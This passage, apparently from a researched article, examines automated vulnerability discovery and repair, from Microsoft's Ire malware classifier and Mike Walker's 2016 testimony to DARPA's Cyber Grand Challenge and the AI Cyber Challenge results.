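This is closer to the autonomy of the Cyber Grand Challenge, but Ire has no equivalent of the contest's automated referee, which checked every proof. No automatic test can settle whether a program is malicious, partly because harmless software may also resist analysis, so the final check is still an expert's opinion.

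Microsoft Research tested Ire on nearly 4,000 files that its other automated systems had failed to classify. When Ire flagged a file as malicious, it was correct 89% of the time, but it caught only 26% of the malware. Together with the reported false-alarm rate of 4%, these figures imply that it caught fewer than 600 of about 2,200 malicious files and wrongly flagged about 70 harmless ones. It did much better on a public collection of Windows drivers, where it caught 83% of the malicious files and 98% of the files it flagged were malicious.

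Ire could therefore take some work off analysts, but it couldn't be trusted to clear a suspicious file. Microsoft planned to use it in its Defender security software under the name Binary Analyzer, and eventually to have it recognise new malware directly in memory.

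## Measuring vulnerability: Walker's public arguments and what happened next

On 19 September 2016, about six weeks after the Cyber Grand Challenge final, Walker appeared before the presidential Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity. In written evidence that takes up less than a page of the commission's *Panelist and Speaker Statements* (2016), he argued that nobody can make software trustworthy without first measuring how vulnerable it is, and that machines like those in his contest might soon make this measurement cheap.

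Walker had appeared in a policy debate before. In its staff biography, Microsoft Research calls him a "contributor and panelist" to *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, a 2014 report by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Report Release* (2014) lists Walker on the panel of experts that discussed the report at its launch on 21 July 2014. The biography doesn't explain what else he contributed. The Langner Group, a security consultancy that covered the launch, wrote that Danzig had drawn on a long list of people in the industry. Walker may have been one of them.

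### What causes breaches

Walker wrote that the vast majority of large data breaches came from "a structural failure of software", often in programs that handle e-mail links and attachments. He saw the same weakness in cars, medical devices and industrial control systems. He rejected the common explanations that breaches came from badly designed internet protocols, careless users, or too little demand for security.

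He gave no figures for this, and other experts put more weight on people. *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (Danzig, 2015), a set of slides based on the report, lists insiders such as Edward Snowden, tricksters who talk employees into helping them, and mismanaged passwords. Neal Ziring of the National Security Agency, who sat on the same panel as Walker at the hearing, named protecting identities and passwords as one of two especially important areas of work, according to the minutes of the Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity (2016).

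Walker considered some apparent human errors to be software failures. If an employee opened an attachment and an intruder took over the computer, Walker blamed the software for letting a document do that, rather than the employee for clicking. He told the commissioners that he wanted people to be able to click wherever they liked, on computers that made the bad choices unavailable.

That answer covers attachments but not stolen passwords. A login page that admits a thief with the right password is working as its owner intended, so a search for vulnerabilities will not flag it. A safer page might also require a physical key, but if every design that could have been safer counts as a structural failure, searching code for flaws no longer measures the problem. Walker's case for measurement does not need the words "vast majority", only the more modest claim that flawed software causes many serious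 breaches.

### Why buyers can't reward secure software

Walker argued that a market cannot find or fund safer software until buyers can easily judge how safe it is. Suppose two companies sell Parrot. One pays for an expert audit, adds the missing length check and charges $12. The other skips the audit and charges $10. The products look the same, so customers buy the cheaper one, and the first company has to stop auditing or lose money.

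At the hearing, Walker gave the example of a couple in Cincinnati who woke in 2014 to a stranger shouting at their baby through a monitor they had connected to the internet. He asked the commissioners what testing and what notice of known flaws should have come with the monitor.

Danzig was less sure that people wanted more security. The Langner Group quotes him as writing that users commonly buy less security than they could get because of the money, trouble and inconvenience. This is weak evidence against Walker, since customers who cannot tell good security from bad have little reason to pay for it.

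Walker's argument fits federal agencies less well. Ziring said they must buy security products that have passed a standard evaluation, so they already had a measurement of sorts. Yet 19 of the 24 major agencies reported significant weaknesses in the security controls over their financial reporting in 2015, according to Gregory Wilshusen of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits them. Wilshusen also found that agencies routinely left security features switched off, often without knowing it. Even if the evaluation measured the wrong things, as Walker could have replied, a better one would not fix that.

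Walker also compared software to buildings. The US standards institute, NIST, has studied for decades how fires start and spread, and building codes reflect what it learned. Walker wanted similar knowledge of how software fails, with the human mind in place of fire. The comparison fits regulation better than it fits his argument about markets, because builders must obey fire codes whether or not customers ask about them. When a commissioner asked who should set the standards for security labels, Walker said this was outside his scope as a technologist.

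### Searching instead of ticking boxes

A security checklist records whether a company has taken certain precautions. Walker wanted to know whether an attacker could still get in, which requires what he called "exhaustive investigation". In 2016, companies got this largely through bug bounties, rewards for outsiders who report flaws. The White House adviser Evan Cooke told the Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity that more than 1,400 people had joined Hack the Pentagon, the Defense Department's first bounty programme, and that 138 of their reports had qualified for payment. But few people can do such work well, and Walker said none of them had the endurance to audit millions of lines of code.

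He thought machines did, citing Mayhem's discovery of 13,000 flaws in Linux software, Google's automated testing of its Chrome browser, and SAGE, a Microsoft system that searched the company's code during development. Counting flaws is a poor measure of danger, though, since Mayhem had turned very few of those it found into working exploits.

Walker was more tolerant of checklists in conversation than in writing. Ziring suggested that cheap automatic tests could set a minimum standard, such as requiring that devices not send personal data unencrypted. Walker called this a great first step. He also described a proposal by Peiter Zatko, the hacker who had preceded him at DARPA, for a software label like the nutrition table on food. It would list what was inside the software, without a rating, and leave the choice to the buyer. Walker noted that programmers already had well-known protections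 that make software harder to attack, so a label could list those immediately, but listing undiscovered flaws would have to wait for better automation.

### When a search finds nothing

If a machine searches a program and finds no flaw, either the program is sound or the machine isn't good enough. Walker acknowledged this when the commissioner Herbert Lin asked what share of flaws the machines had found, replying that "you can only speak to the percentage you know about". He then cited the 2015 qualifier, where DARPA had an answer key, which ordinary software doesn't have. The minutes give his figure as 79% of the programs, although he had said 73% elsewhere.

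Biologists face a similar problem when they count frogs in a pond. The security analyst Dan Geer proposed borrowing their method, which David Leppik discusses in a reader's comment on Schneier's *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (2015). Suppose two teams search the same program separately. The first finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, of which 5 are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about a quarter of all the flaws:

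estimated total = (20 × 15) / 5 = 60

Together, the teams have found 30 different flaws, which leaves about 30 undiscovered. Both teams have to search before anyone makes repairs because, as Leppik points out, reporting a flaw is like taking a frog out of the pond. The estimate will usually be too low, because easy flaws turn up on both lists, which inflates the overlap, while the hardest ones appear on neither. If neither team finds anything, the formula gives zero divided by zero.

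Walker's remarks on bug bounties suggest a better answer. He said that a vendor offering a small prize pays out often, while one offering a large prize pays out rarely or never. An unclaimed prize of $200,000 suggests that finding and using a flaw in the software costs more than that, which is useful for a buyer or an insurer to know. It doesn't prove that the software has no flaws, and even the estimate of cost is uncertain, because a hacker might sell the exploit to someone who pays more.

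An automated standard could work the same way. A laboratory would attack each product with the same machine and the same computing budget, and record how long it took to break in. The results would rank products without certifying any of them as flawless. The ranking would become outdated whenever somebody built a better machine, and manufacturers might learn to beat the test without making their products safer, as the 2016 finalists did with the penalty for extra memory. Walker warned that any standard for threats faces "a bar that is constantly moving".

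For small programs, a mathematical proof can do better than a search for vulnerabilities. Walker described a DARPA project, HACMS, that tried to prove that about 50,000 lines of code had no vulnerabilities, which he said was enough code to run a pacemaker or a car. But Danzig's slides listed Microsoft's operating system at 50 million lines, a thousand times as many. A proof also covers only the kinds of failure that someone thought to specify.

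### Cars, chess and the first aeroplane

Walker expected automation to fix vulnerabilities as well as measure them. He told a reporter that a computer system was like a wall a million miles long. Hackers need only one crack, but "the defense has to guard the entire wall", according to the summary in the Benton Institute's *How the audacious Pentagon agency that invented the Internet is now trying...*. He thought only a computer could find and fill every crack. On the day of the 2016 final, he said he was confident the contest would hasten the end of the attackers' "inherent advantage", as quoted in DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016).

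At a security conference in New York after the final, Walker asked the audience to imagine managing a network and getting an urgent text message from an AI. The AI has caught an intruder using an unknown flaw, and has written and installed a patch in 20 seconds. "It may be hard to believe, but I believe it is coming," he said, according to Knefel in *DARPA's Automated Bug Hunter Could Revolutionize Cybersecurity*.

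He supported the forecast with comparisons to earlier machines. When he launched the contest, he called DARPA's desert races for driverless vehicles "the dawn of the self-driving car revolution" (DARPA, 2013). None of the entrants in the first race got further than 12 kilometres along a 240-kilometre course, according to Scientific American's *Robot Hackers Could Be the Future of Cybersecurity*. Walker noted that the Wright brothers' first flight hadn't gone very far either. The year after that race, vehicles drove themselves through Beer Bottle Pass, a mountain road in Nevada, and Walker said this was when engineers began to believe that AI would someday drive people around. At the hearing, he said that security had not yet had its "Deep Blue" moment, when a computer would beat the best human experts as IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997.

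These are good reasons not to dismiss a technology because its first demonstration is unimpressive, but they say little about who will benefit from it. A car crossing a desert has no opponent who studies it and changes the course in response. A chess player does have an opponent, but neither has an advantage if both own Deep Blue.

### The attacker's copy of the machine

Commissioner Peter Lee, who worked at Microsoft, raised this problem at the hearing. Walker had just explained how automation would change the economics of an attack. At Pwn2Own, an annual hacking contest, organisers had offered $200,000 for breaking into any of four fully updated browsers, and contestants broke into all four. If machines repaired a browser flaw after its first use, the attacker would have to spend another $200,000 to attack the next victim. Walker later made the same argument for Freta.

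Lee asked whether this would still hold if attackers had the same machines. The minutes record Walker's reply as "The democratization of the technology favors the status quo." This may have been a concession, since by DARPA's account attackers dominated the status quo, but the minutes are a rough transcript and may not give his meaning accurately. In the next sentence, for example, they have Walker saying that the technology that broke the browsers was available as Mechanical Phish, though that system could handle only the simplest ordinary programs.

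Walker had given a clearer answer two months earlier, reported in MIT Technology Review's *DARPA Hopes Automation Can Create the Perfect Hacker*. He said it was uncertain whether the contest's techniques would work on real software at all, and that if everyone had the tools, misuse would not be feasible "because the bugs that will be found will already have been patched".

The first point was only temporarily reassuring, since Walker hoped the techniques would improve. The second is a serious argument. Parrot's maker has the source code and can run the machine before releasing the program, when no attacker has a copy. If the machine finds the missing length check and the maker adds it, an attacker who later runs the same machine won't find that flaw.

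But an attacker can spend more computing time on a program than its maker did, and some old programs no longer have a maker to test them. Ziring told the commissioners that securing 99% of systems instead of 80% hardly makes an attacker's job harder, because the attacker finds the remaining 1% and moves from there to the others.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA took up the problem again in 2023 with the AI Cyber Challenge. Andrew Carney managed it for DARPA and ARPA-H, the government's health research agency. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, explains that teams again built cyber reasoning systems, but these used large language models and searched real open-source projects written in C and Java. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, describes Walker's contest as a proof of concept on "a contrived computer architecture" and the new contest as building on it.

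The organisers planted flaws in the projects for the final, whose results DARPA announced in August 2025. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. These are the combined results of all seven finalists, from ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*:

| Type of flaw | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 54 | 43 |
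| Real, in C programs | 6 | 0 |
| Real, in Java programs | 12 | 11 |

The sources disagree on how many flaws the organisers had planted or otherwise knew about. The systems found 86% of them if the total was 63, or 77% if it was 70. Both figures are far above the 37% that DARPA reports for the semifinal a year earlier. No percentage can be calculated for the real flaws because nobody knows how many the systems missed. Even so, the results were much better evidence that automated search works on ordinary software than the 2016 final was. The systems did not compete against human experts, so the contest did not test whether Walker's "Deep Blue" moment had arrived.

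DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, compared with bug bounties that range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The $152 covers one successful submission, which could be a proof, a patch, an assessment of an existing bug report, or a bundle of these, so it isn't the cost of finding a new flaw. The teams spent about $359,000 on computing and language models, or roughly $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws. That figure overstates the cost to a customer who would run one system instead of seven, but neither figure includes the cost of developing the systems. Both are low enough to support Walker's prediction that automation would make thorough searches widely affordable.

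### From patch to repair

The systems took 45 minutes on average to produce a patch. At the 2016 hearing, Walker had said that software makers took an average of 24 days. The systems were far faster, even if those 24 days include work that the contest left out, but a patch protects a computer only once it is installed.

Suppose an attacker and Parrot's maker both discover the missing check on the same morning, and the slowest customers take 90 days to install any patch. If the maker takes 24 days to write the patch, those customers are exposed for 114 days. A machine that lets the maker write it in 45 minutes cuts their exposure to about 90 days, a reduction of about a fifth. The patch may also help other attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

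Slow patching was already a known problem when Walker testified. Wilshusen told the same hearing that federal agencies consistently failed to apply critical security patches on time, and that large agencies often could not keep up with the patches. Walker's imagined AI avoids the delay by installing its own patch. The machines in his contest did this too, but a faulty patch only lost them points. A hospital has more reason to test a patch before letting a machine install it.

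Open-source software adds another step, because a project's maintainers have to review and accept a patch before users can get it. After the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA offered the finalists $1.4 million in bonuses for finding and fixing flaws in important open-source software, capped at $10,000 per project, and tracked how they worked with the maintainers. The teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time the programme ended in March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but that figure doesn't show how many fixes had reached users.

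Some of the contest's winners also helped build MDASH, the bug-finding system Microsoft introduced in May 2026. A company that uses such a system on its own code before release can fix the flaws without customers having to install a patch.
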